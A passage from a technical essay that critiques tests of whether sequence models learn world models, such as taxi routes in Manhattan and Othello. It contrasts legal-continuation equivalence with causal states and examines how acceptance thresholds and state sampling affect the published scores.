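The high scores also come from comparing prompts at the same step. Across steps, only about a quarter of the neurons assigned to a state were among the most active when that state came up. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model using different neurons at different steps, whereas an automaton's state does not depend on how many steps it took to reach it. After training on sequences of up to 20 inputs, the model was right on 99% of sequences of length 20, 52.7% of length 23 and none of length 30. An LSTM was right at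 all these lengths. The chess models similarly failed beyond the length of their training games.

Other experiments show that the model relies heavily on the last state it wrote. When the researchers replaced that state with a wrong one, the model found the correct next state only 1.7% of the time, no better than guessing among 60 states. Wrong states further back made almost no difference. Training on sequences with a wrong last state raised accuracy to 89.6%, apparently because the model learned to recover the correct state from its internal activity at the previous step.

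A language model could write down the state in a seating puzzle too, by listing the arrangements still possible after each clue. Two equivalent sets of clues would then lead to the same list, and the model could judge a further clue from that list alone.

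## Legal continuations compared with causal states

In every test so far, two histories share a state if the same continuations are legal after both, regardless of how likely those continuations are. But a next-token predictor learns probabilities, and these can differ after two histories that allow the same continuations. A model that has learned its training data perfectly will then predict differently after the two histories, and a tester may record the difference as a failure.

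Computational mechanics, a theory from physics about patterns in random processes, groups histories by probability instead. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the idea in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved its main theorems. Let P(x | s) be the probability that a process continues the history s with x. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if

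P(x | s₁) = P(x | s₂) for every continuation x.

Shalizi and Crutchfield state this condition for processes with infinitely long histories, but it works equally well for the finite histories of a game or a taxi ride. They also describe how to reach the causal states in stages. The first stage groups histories that give the same probabilities to the next token. The second splits these groups by the probabilities of the next two tokens, the third by those of the next three, and so on. The same procedure with sets of legal continuations instead of probabilities leads to the Myhill–Nerode classes.

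According to their first theorem, the causal state predicts the future as well as the entire history does. They also prove that any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states, except for histories whose total probability is zero. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* adds a theorem by Blackwell and Girshick, by which such a summary is enough to choose the best strategy under any loss function. An *optimal predictor*, meaning one whose probabilities equal those of the process that generated its training data, must therefore store at least a history's causal state, and can store more.

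### Every causal state lies inside one Myhill–Nerode class

Let L be the process's own language, the set of sequences to which it gives positive probability. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are possible histories in the same causal state. Then for every continuation x,

s₁x is in L ⇔ P(x | s₁) > 0 ⇔ P(x | s₂) > 0 ⇔ s₂x is in L,

so s₁ and s₂ are Myhill–Nerode equivalent. The converse fails because L records only whether a probability is positive, not how large it is. One class can contain many causal states.

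As in a DFA, the current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state. If there are finitely many causal states, we can turn them into a DFA for L by erasing the probabilities and sending every impossible token to a reject state. This DFA may have more states than necessary. Merging the states that allow the same continuations gives the smallest DFA.

A single definition covers both notions. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, call two histories equivalent if, after any continuation, a model's next-token distributions match in some chosen sense. If two distributions match when they give positive probability to the same tokens, the result is a grouping by legal continuations. If they match only when they are equal, the result is a grouping by the probabilities of all futures. Other choices are possible,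 such as requiring the same top-ranked tokens, and each can produce a different automaton from the same model. (Strictly, their definition also compares the model after impossible continuations, which the other two definitions ignore.)

An optimal predictor therefore passes Vafa and colleagues' compression test whenever both histories belong to the same causal state. It gives every future the same probability after both, so it accepts the same continuations at any acceptance threshold ε. If the process gives every legal token a probability above ε after every legal history, the optimal predictor accepts exactly the legal continuations and scores perfectly on all the tests. When neither condition holds, it can lose points for predicting the data's probabilities correctly.

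### A process where the two notions coincide

The *golden mean process* produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. In the version in *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies*, the two are equally likely, except that a 0 must be followed by a 1, so a sequence is illegal only if it contains two 0s in a row. This leaves 2 legal sequences of length one, 3 of length two, 5 of length three and 8 of length four. The ratio of each count to the one before approaches the golden mean, about 1.618, which gives the process its name.

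*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) identifies the process's two causal states as the pasts that end in 0 and the pasts that end in 1. These are also the Myhill–Nerode classes of its legal histories, because a 0 is legal after a 1 but not after another 0. An optimal predictor gives a 0 a probability of one half after a 1 and zero after a 0, so it scores perfectly at ε = 0.01.

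The empty history is an exception. If the process has been running long before anyone observes it, the first symbol is a 1 with probability 2/3, which matches neither causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this kind of state *transient* because the observer has not yet seen enough to identify the current state. The Myhill–Nerode relation puts the empty history in the same class as histories that end in 1, since both can continue with either symbol.

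The duty roster behaves similarly if a fair coin flip determines duty or rest whenever duty is allowed. Its causal states are then q₀, q₁ and q₂. But if the chance of duty rose to 60% after two rest days in a row, q₀ would split into two causal states, although the same rosters would be legal.

### A chain where the optimal predictor fails

Consider a process with three tokens, in which the latest token alone determines the probabilities of the next:

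| Latest token | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| c | 0.4975 | 0.005 | 0.4975 |

Every sequence of these tokens is possible, so there is one Myhill–Nerode class and no reject state. But there are two causal states, because b is four times as likely after an a or a b as after a c.

Suppose a tester runs the compression test on an optimal predictor at ε = 0.01, with a first history that ends in a and a second that ends in c. The pair fails if any of the 30 continuations sampled after the first history begins with b, because b has a probability of only 0.005 after the second history. Later tokens can't cause a failure, because once the same token is added to both histories, their latest tokens match. The chance that at least one continuation begins with b is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. With 300 continuations, it would be 99.8%.

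In the opposite order, the optimal predictor always passes, because b falls below the threshold after the first history and the tester never samples it. If the tester draws both histories independently from the process, about a quarter of the pairs are in the order that can fail. The optimal predictor's average score is then about 0.89 with 30 continuations and about 0.75 with an unlimited number.

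A uniform guesser, which gives each token a probability of 1/3, accepts everything and gets a perfect compression score of 1. Yet its average surprise per token, the quantity that next-token training minimizes, is much worse than the optimal predictor's, at 1.58 bits compared with 1.08. A more troubling case is a predictor that ignores the history and always gives b its long-run frequency of 1.3%. It also gets a perfect compression score, and its average surprise is only 0.0035 bits above the optimum, so whether a predictor passes depends on a difference too small to notice in the training loss.

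The optimal predictor gives every token a positive probability, so it is correct about which tokens are legal and recovers the automaton by the original definition. The threshold made a difference in probability look like a difference in legality. Any threshold below 0.005 would prevent this particular failure, though lowering the threshold has drawbacks.

Treating histories with similar probabilities as one state would not solve the problem cleanly, because there may be no unique way to group them. Carrasco and colleagues point out that similarity, unlike equality, is not transitive. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 0.5% is close to 1.3%, and 1.3% is close to 2%, but 0.5% is not close to 2%.

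### Structure that legality does not reveal

In the three-token chain, the tests penalize a good predictor for a small difference in probability. They can also miss large differences. *Mess3* is a process with three hidden states and three tokens, 0, 1 and 2. At each step it emits a token and may move to another hidden state. An observer sees only the tokens, and the best summary of that history is a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each hidden state.

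*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives the probabilities for Mess3 in terms of two parameters, α and x. Every token has a positive probability from each hidden state, so every sequence of tokens is possible and there is only one Myhill–Nerode class.

With α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, for example, each hidden state emits its most likely token about 77% of the time and each of the others about 11% of the time. If all three hidden states are equally likely at the start, the probability that the next token is 0 is about 76% after the history 00 and 50% after 10. The two histories have the same latest token and allow the same continuations, but they belong to different causal states. Unless α or x is exactly 1/3, any two different belief states give different next-token probabilities, so each belief state is a separate causal state.

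The belief states of the Mess3 process form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next token of this process and found that a linear map could recover the fractal from the model's activations.

None of this can affect the compression and distinction scores. For the parameters above, an optimal predictor gives every token a probability of at least 11%, so at ε = 0.01 it accepts every continuation after every history, as a uniform guesser does. Both get a perfect compression score, and the distinction test cannot be applied because it compares pairs of states and there is only one state. The graded measure by Laufer and Kleinberg compares probabilities, but it requires similar behaviour after histories that reach the same automaton state. All histories of Mess3 reach the same state, so the measure would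 count it as an error that the optimal predictor's predictions differ between belief states.

### Random walks through Manhattan

The best possible score on the Manhattan tests depends on the routes used for training. Vafa and colleagues do not report what an optimal predictor would score on each of their three training sets, but these scores can largely be derived from their description of how they made the routes. The derivations here treat routes for held-out origin-destination pairs as part of the same process.

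In the random-walk data, a trip's destination is simply the place where the walk stopped. Suppose that a taxi bound for destination D has made t moves and is now at intersection v, which has d(v) exits. Let p(n) be the probability that a walk has n moves in total, and let h(k, u) be the probability that a random walk starting at u is at D after k moves. Turn a leads from v to the intersection va. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the possible next tokens are proportional to these weights:

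weight of turn a = (1/d(v)) × the sum of p(n) · h(n − t − 1, va) over all n > t

weight of the end token = p(t) if v = D, and 0 otherwise

The probabilities of the origin and the earlier turns appear in every weight, so they cancel out. The remaining terms depend only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far. These three values and the next token determine the next three values, so two histories that agree on all three belong to the same causal state.

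The street automaton tracks the intersection and the destination but not the number of moves, so one of its states can contain up to about a hundred causal states. The number of moves matters most near the maximum length. If a taxi is one block from its destination with one move left, an optimal predictor gives the turn towards the destination a probability of 1. At the same position after only ten moves, it would normally accept the other exits too. A compression test with histories of different lengths could therefore penalize an optimal predictor.

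The published test avoids this problem because Vafa and colleagues pair histories of equal length. Both histories in a pair belong to the same causal state, so an optimal predictor would score 1 at any threshold. The random-walk model scored 0.50, so it failed to learn the process that generated its data, not just the rules of the street network.

The same argument applies to Othello games in which each legal move is equally likely. The board alone determines the probabilities, so an optimal predictor would score 1 on compression. The synthetic Othello model scored 0.98.

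The weights also help to interpret two findings by Beckmann and colleagues. The random-walk model has a goal compass. Although it was trained on aimless walks, the destination token contains information about where each walk went. A turn gets more weight if a random walk is more likely to reach D from the next intersection, and this usually favours turns towards D. When D is far away and few moves are left, an optimal predictor has to predict an almost direct route to it.

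The second finding is that the model reached its destination in only 81% of trips between random pairs. Beckmann and colleagues note that the model imitates the meandering of its training walks and often runs out of moves. But meandering alone doesn't explain the failures, because every training walk meandered and still ended at its stated destination. An exact copy of the process that generated those walks would also arrive whenever the destination was within reach, because it gives zero probability to any turn that makes arrival impossible.

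A turn that makes it too late to arrive is still legal in the street automaton, so the optimal predictor's distinction recall should be slightly below 1. The model's recall rounds to 1.00, which would fit with its accepting some of these turns.

Learning all these probabilities from examples is difficult because there are about 2.1 billion combinations of intersection, destination and number of moves, and only 4.7 billion training tokens, or little more than two per combination. The examples are also very unevenly distributed, and combinations late in a trip but far from the destination hardly occur. The model has to generalize to these combinations, and it loses its position most often on them.

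### Shortest routes on fifty altered maps

In the noisy data, each ride has about ten different routes on average, taken from the 50 altered maps. If we treat a ride's routes as equally likely, the optimal probability of turn a after history s is

(number of the ride's routes that begin with sa) / (number of the ride's routes that begin with s)

The optimal predictor's probabilities for the next turn can depend on the origin and on every turn so far. Suppose two taxis from different origins reach the same intersection after the same number of moves and have the same destination. Four of the first taxi's possible routes begin with its history, and all four continue north. Five of the second taxi's possible routes begin with its history, of which three continue north and two east. The optimal predictor gives east a probability of 0.4 after the second history and zero after the first. A compression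 test that samples continuations after the second history will almost certainly record a failure, although both predictions are correct.

The earlier turns matter because every ride uses one of the same 50 maps. A taxi that avoids a normally fast avenue gives evidence about which map is in use, and that map also determines the best streets ahead. If the researchers had sampled new street lengths for each ride, the earlier turns would reveal much less about the streets ahead.

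The optimal compression score can thus be below 1, but how far below depends on the 50 maps, and calculating it would require the routes themselves. The 0.01 threshold does not affect it, because a ride has at most 50 routes, so any turn that continues one of them has a probability of at least 1/50. Without the optimal score for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the noisy-paths model's low score of 0.05 is due to error.

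### One shortest route per ride

With ordinary shortest paths, each pair of origin and destination has only one route, so an optimal predictor assigns probability 1 to one token at every step and 0 to all other legal turns.

This puts a strict limit on distinction recall. No member of a boundary is the beginning of another, so a single route can begin with at most one of them. If the boundary has B members, an optimal predictor's recall for that pair is at most 1/B. For five members the limit is 0.20, which is also the shortest-paths model's average recall. Low recall is therefore no evidence that the model failed to learn these data, though the match doesn't show that the model is close to optimal, because the average limit depends on the street map.

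An optimal predictor might even treat different parts of the city alike. Suppose one taxi is in Harlem and another is in SoHo, and both have to go two blocks north and stop. Their futures are identical, so they are in the same causal state, even though the street automaton puts them in different states. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which concerns the process's own language. The street automaton describes a much larger language, which includes many routes that the process never produces.

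The compression test seems fairer at first, because the rest of a shortest route is itself the shortest route from the current intersection to the destination, wherever the taxi started. An optimal predictor therefore passes whenever both histories could be the start of a shortest route.

Most test histories could not begin a shortest route, because Vafa and colleagues generate them as backward random walks. If every intersection had two incoming streets, there would be about a million different 20-move walks to any given intersection. At most 4,580 of these, one for each origin, could begin a shortest route to a given destination, which is less than half a percent. The data do not determine what an optimal predictor should do after any of the others. Shalizi and Crutchfield observe that mishandling histories with zero probability makes no discernible difference to predictions.

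For an optimal predictor, the test's filter on improbable histories would remove all the impossible ones, and the remaining pairs would score 1. A real model can give impossible turns a probability above 1%, so some impossible histories will remain. The shortest-paths model's published score of 0.10 may therefore combine failures on histories where the data determine the right prediction with failures on histories where they don't, and it does not separate the two.

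The table compares the optimal predictor with the trained models:

| Training routes | What determines the optimal prediction | Compression, optimal | Compression, model | Recall, optimal | Recall, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | Intersection, destination and number of moves | 1 | 0.50 | Slightly below 1 | 1.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Possibly the origin and every turn so far | Can be below 1 | 0.05 | Below 1 | 0.24 |
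| Shortest paths | Intersection and destination | 1 if both histories can occur | 0.10 | At most 1/B for each pair | 0.20 |

### Learning the rules or learning the process

Myhill–Nerode classes are the right standard for deciding whether a model has learned the rules of a domain, and causal states are the right standard for whether it has learned the process that produced its data. Next-token training directly rewards only learning the process, as does next-latent prediction, whose belief states must determine the probabilities of all futures.

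A predictor can capture legal continuations without capturing causal states, and vice versa. One that tracks the taxi exactly but gives each exit the same probability has learned every street in Manhattan, yet it predicts efficient routes poorly. An optimal predictor of shortest routes never makes a wrong turn on an ordinary trip, but its training data doesn't determine what it should do after a detour. Its failure on the tests is a useful warning if it will be used in a navigation system that has to handle closed roads, even though it has learned everything it could from its data. The failure is irrelevant if the predictor will only be used to forecast where taxis will go.

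A tester can check whether a model has learned the process by comparing its probabilities with the optimal ones. The formula for random walks makes this feasible in Manhattan, because repeatedly multiplying a 4,580 by 4,580 table of one-step probabilities gives every value of h. The comparison would need no acceptance threshold and would measure how far the random-walk model's predictions are from the best possible ones at each point in a trip.

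## How the scores depend on the tester's choices

The published scores cannot do without an acceptance threshold, because a trained network gives every token some probability. Vafa and colleagues used ε = 0.01 for their main results and then repeated the Manhattan tests with three other values:

| ε | Random walks: compression | Random walks: distinction precision | Random walks: distinction recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: distinction recall |
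|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

These runs used smaller samples than the main results, with standard errors of up to 0.06, so the scores in the 0.01 row differ slightly from those given earlier.

As the threshold ε falls, the model accepts more turns. Legal but unlikely turns are then accepted after both histories in the compression test, which raises the compression score. Eventually illegal turns are accepted too, and the model no longer separates different states. For the random-walk model, recall on the distinction test is 0.97 at ε = 10⁻⁴ but 0.11 at 10⁻⁶, so the model probably gives most of the illegal turns in that test probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

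Vafa and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and recall, but the shortest-paths model's compression and recall both rise as ε falls from 0.1 to 10⁻⁴. A model of efficient driving accepts many legal turns only at a low threshold, so lowering ε can also raise its recall.

They also write that their conclusions are stable, because every model has an incoherent world model at every value of ε. Their examples come from the two ends of the range, where one of the random-walk model's scores is very low. At ε = 10⁻⁴, none of its scores is very low. The model draws 97% of the true distinctions and almost no false ones, and it treats the two histories alike in 79% of pairs that share a state. It still hasn't recovered the automaton, but "incoherent" is a strong word for these scores. The random-walk model ranks first on compression at all four thresholds, so that ranking is more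 stable than how far the models fall short.

The value of ε determines which histories enter the test, which continuations the tester samples after the first history, and which tokens count as accepted after the second. Lowering it makes the judgement more lenient but also admits more unusual histories and continuations, and the table doesn't separate these effects.

No threshold suits every purpose, but the intended use narrows the choice. Suppose every intersection has two legal directions and six illegal ones, and a model gives each illegal direction a probability of 0.9%. At ε = 0.01, the model counts as rejecting all six. But a taxi that samples its turns from this model leaves the street network on 5.4% of turns, and therefore on about 96% of 60-turn trips. If each illegal direction had a probability of 0.009%, only about 3% of such trips would fail. A taxi that always takes the top-ranked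 turn would make no such errors in either case.

### Accepting tokens by rank

Vafa and colleagues also tried two acceptance rules that people commonly use when generating text. *Top-k* accepts the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* accepts the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds p. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 35%, 4.5% and 0.5%, top-2 accepts two of them, top-p accepts two at p = 0.9 and three at p = 0.99, and the usual threshold of 0.01 accepts three. For the random-walk model, the scores were:

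| Acceptance rule | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Top-2 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Top-4 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-p, p = 0.999 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard errors go up to 0.08. The paper concludes from these results, as it does from those using the threshold, that no model has recovered the map and that the random-walk model does best. That is broadly right, although the random-walk and shortest-paths models tie on compression under top-2.

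The top-k scores are hard to interpret because top-k accepts the same number of tokens everywhere, while the number of legal turns varies. At an intersection with one exit, top-2 makes even an exact predictor accept an illegal turn. Under top-1, the model accepts only its top-ranked token at each step, so all 30 sampled continuations are identical. The compression test then checks whether that continuation is the same after both histories, and a pair can fail because two legal turns are almost equally likely. Top-p scores are more informative because top-p adapts to the number of plausible turns. At p = 0.999, the model draws every true distinction and passes the compression test on almost three-quarters of the pairs.

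Balogh and Jelasity object that the probability threshold is ad hoc and that the results are sensitive to it. The ablations support the objection about sensitivity, at least for compression. Balogh and Jelasity's own search for illegal moves avoids the threshold but still depends on how the model picks a move.

*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model* (2024) criticizes the wider practice of testing language models by their accuracy on formal languages. A language model defines a probability distribution and a formal language is a set, so such a test has to treat the model as a classifier. The paper instead trains models on sequences from randomly generated probabilistic automata, whose exact probabilities are known, and measures the *KL divergence*, the average extra surprise from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones.

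Scoring by KL divergence removes the threshold, but the tester has to know every true probability, not just which tokens are legal. KL divergence also penalizes small amounts of probability on illegal tokens only slightly. A model that is exact except for moving 0.1% of its probability to illegal turns at every step has a divergence of only about 0.0014 bits per turn, but about 6% of its 60-turn trips leave the street network.

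### One rejected token among 1,800

With 30 continuations of about 60 tokens each, a pair of histories has to pass about 1,800 checks. If each check fails independently with probability p, the pair passes them all with probability (1 − p)¹⁸⁰⁰. Under this assumption, the random-walk model's compression scores at the four thresholds correspond to failure rates of about 0.1%, 0.04%, 0.013% and 0.0006% per token.

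Failures lower the score less when they cluster. At an average failure rate of 0.04%, the score is 0.49 if failures occur separately. If they come in bursts of five within one continuation, there are a fifth as many bursts as there would be separate failures, and the score rises to 0.87.

Failures can also cluster in certain pairs. Let g be the probability that the model accepts, after the second history, a random continuation generated after the first. The pair passes with probability g³⁰, so the published score estimates the average of g³⁰ over all pairs. A simple graded score would report the average of g. The difference can be large:

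| Model | Value of g | All-or-nothing score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failures in every pair | 0.977 for every pair | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Failures concentrated in half of the pairs | 1 for half of the pairs, 0.2 for the rest | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The all-or-nothing score cannot distinguish a model that occasionally slips everywhere from one that has fragmented half of its states badly.

The ablation on sample size by Vafa and colleagues gives some evidence about clustering. Their shortest-paths model had compression scores of 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10 with 10, 20 and 30 continuations. If g were the same for every pair, a score of 0.10 with 30 continuations would imply 0.46 with 10. The actual 0.14 means that most pairs fail within the first few continuations, so the large number of checks doesn't explain this model's low score.

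The paper concludes that the number of sampled continuations matters little, but it reports results only for the shortest-paths model, whose score is already near the minimum. The random-walk model would be a better test. If its failures were spread evenly over pairs, its score of 0.50 would become 0.79 with 10 continuations and 0.001 with 300. If half of its pairs never failed and the other half failed immediately, the score would stay at 0.50 for any number of continuations.

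The random-walk model's failures are probably concentrated in certain pairs too. Beckmann and colleagues measured an average risk of 28% that a continuation leaves the street network. If every continuation had that risk, and any illegal turn made its pair fail, about one pair in 19,000 would pass, but about half do. Some of these pairs may pass because the model accepts the same illegal turn after both histories. But the risk also varies greatly between pairs, as the experiment with shifted destinations showed.

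A graded score could keep more detail than the average of g. It could record how many tokens the model accepts before the first disagreement, or how far the probabilities differ at that point. Laufer and Kleinberg's measure of divergence takes the second approach. But all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for testing whether a model has recovered an automaton, because recovery in the strict sense allows no exceptions.

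### Which states count

The tester gets a single score by averaging over states, so the score depends on how often each state appears in the sample. Vafa and colleagues sample every combination of the taxi's current intersection and destination with equal probability, regardless of how common it is in the training data.

The duty roster shows how much the weighting of states can matter. If a coin toss decides between duty and rest whenever duty is allowed, the process spends 4/7 of its time in q₀, 2/7 in q₁ and 1/7 in q₂. Suppose a predictor always fails the compression test in q₂ and always passes it in the other two states. Its score is 2/3 (about 0.67) if the states are weighted equally and 6/7 (about 0.86) if they are weighted by how often they occur.

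In Manhattan the difference is probably greater, because the random-walk model does worst in situations that rarely come up in its training data. Half of its training rides start within 9 moves of their destination. Beckmann and colleagues also grouped the 146 pairs of histories they inspected by distance:

| Distance to the destination (moves) | Pairs | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 18 | 0.722 |
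| 21–40 | 45 | 0.622 |
| 41–60 | 49 | 0.184 |
| 61 or more | 34 | 0.059 |

The overall score in this sample is 0.36, but 57% of the pairs are more than 40 moves from their destination. If the distances had matched those of ordinary training rides, the score would have been much higher, perhaps around 0.7, although 18 pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

A score weighted by frequency would estimate how consistently the model behaves on the kinds of input it normally gets. The tester would take a history from a held-out ride, find or construct another likely history that reaches the same state, and compare the model's continuations of the two. The score is useful if future trips will resemble the training rides. If they won't, the weights should come from the expected trips. A navigation service, for example, gets many more long trips than a collection of random walks contains.

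A score that weights states by how often they occur would have the same weakness as ordinary next-token accuracy, since failures in rare states would hardly affect it. Sampling states uniformly is therefore better for measuring how much of the automaton a model has recovered. It is best to report both scores, or separate scores for common and rare states.

The two main experiments also sample differently, with common openings overrepresented in the Othello test and all states equally likely to be chosen in the Manhattan test. The synthetic Othello model's score of 0.98 and the random-walk model's score of 0.50 are therefore averages over very different kinds of situation, and some of the gap may come from the sampling.

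### The choice of states

The tests also require the true automaton, and a mistake in it can turn a correct prediction into a recorded failure.

In their Manhattan graph, Vafa and colleagues split a real intersection into several states where a turn is open only to traffic from a certain direction, because two taxis at that intersection can then have different exits. If they had used a single state, a model that correctly allowed only one of the taxis to make the turn would have failed the compression test.

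A similar problem arises in chess. If each player moves a rook out and back, the pieces return to the same squares, but neither player can castle with that rook anymore. A tester who defines the state as the arrangement of the pieces will record a false distinction when a model correctly allows castling only if the rooks have not moved.

A tester can also divide states too finely. If two states have the same legal continuations, the boundary between them is empty in both orders, and any difference in how the model treats them counts as false, even though the tester wanted a distinction. Reducing the automaton to its smallest equivalent form prevents this problem, but it can't correct wrong rules.

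### Worlds that are infinite or random

Two histories can be compared even when the world has infinitely many states. For example, suppose a sequence of brackets is legal if it can still be extended into a balanced one. The state is the number of open brackets, which has no upper limit. Two closing brackets are legal when two brackets are open but not when only one is, so this continuation separates the two states as it would in a finite automaton. However, the tester can't draw uniformly from infinitely many states, so the score depends even more on the sampling weights.

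Balogh and Jelasity avoid this problem because their test of soundness needs only the legal next tokens after each history. Laufer and Kleinberg discuss extending their graded measure to languages that no finite automaton recognizes.

Randomness creates a different difficulty because one history can lead to several possible states. If only legality matters, the tester can treat the set of possible states as the state. In the seating puzzles, for example, the state is the set of arrangements that fit the clues. Rabin and Scott proved in 1959 that using sets of states this way turns any nondeterministic finite automaton with n states into a deterministic one with at most 2ⁿ states. If the likelihood of each possibility also matters, the tester needs belief states or causal states.

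### Worlds without a known automaton

Vafa and colleagues hope to apply their ideas in scientific fields such as chemistry, where nobody can write down the automaton. Part of the compression test still works if the tester has another way to know that two histories are equivalent. Kunievsky and Evans, for example, compared answers to rephrased requests without a list of all possible intents. The distinction scores require more information, because the tester has to know which differences are real.

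Another option is to learn an automaton from the model. Carrasco and colleagues adapt the L* algorithm to learn a *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton*, in which each state has its own next-token probabilities. Their version fills the L* table with the model's next-token distributions instead of yes-or-no answers, and provisionally treats two histories as the same state if all their entries match. They prove that the algorithm finds the smallest automaton that fits the model if the chosen way of matching distributions sorts the histories into finitely many classes.

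The tester still has to decide when two distributions match. One method, *quantization*, divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and counts two distributions as matching if each token's probability falls in the same interval in both. Using ten intervals replaces the single acceptance threshold with nine, at 10%, 20% and so on, so 11% matches 19% but 19% does not match 21%.

If the tester treats states as similar when their probabilities differ by no more than a fixed amount, even the number of states can be ambiguous, because similarity is not transitive. Carrasco and colleagues give an example with three states in which the probability of another token is 50%, 40% and 60%. With a tolerance of 15 percentage points, the 50% state is similar to both of the others, but they are not similar to each other. If the tester groups the 50% state with the 40% state, the automaton still needs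 three states, because the two states in the group lead to different groups. If the tester groups the 50% state with the 60% state, two states are enough, and nothing in the model determines which grouping is right.

In a more extreme case, no finite grouping exists. Suppose sequences consist of the single token "a", and a model predicts another "a" with 40% probability after 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on tokens, with ever larger gaps, and with 60% probability after every other length. A one-state automaton that always predicts 50% is never off by more than ten points. But the histories of length 1, 2, 4, 7 and so on all have different futures, because the gap to the next 40% prediction is different each time. With a tolerance of 15 points, no two of them can share a group, so an algorithm that builds states by grouping similar histories will miss this good one-state approximation.

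Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, applied this kind of learning to the language model GPT-2. A small automaton restricted the text to phrases such as "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by a field such as medicine or art, and the model could choose only between its two most likely options at each step. Such limits give many continuations a probability of zero, so they changed the definition of equivalence to ignore impossible continuations. On random automata with about 1,000 states, compared with 21 million in the Manhattan automaton, this change made learning about 24 times as fast as with the standard method.

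The probabilities in the automaton learned from GPT-2 varied considerably with a setting of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One setting kept "medicine" as a single token, while the other split it into "med", "ic" and "ine", so the researchers had to multiply three probabilities to get the word's probability. The testers of taxi routes and board games avoid this choice because they define the tokens themselves.

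Testers also have no exact way to check whether a learned automaton matches a large language model on every sequence, so the researchers looked for counterexamples by sampling from the automaton. Even an automaton that matched perfectly would describe only the model, so a tester would still need independent knowledge of the world to judge whether the model is right about it.
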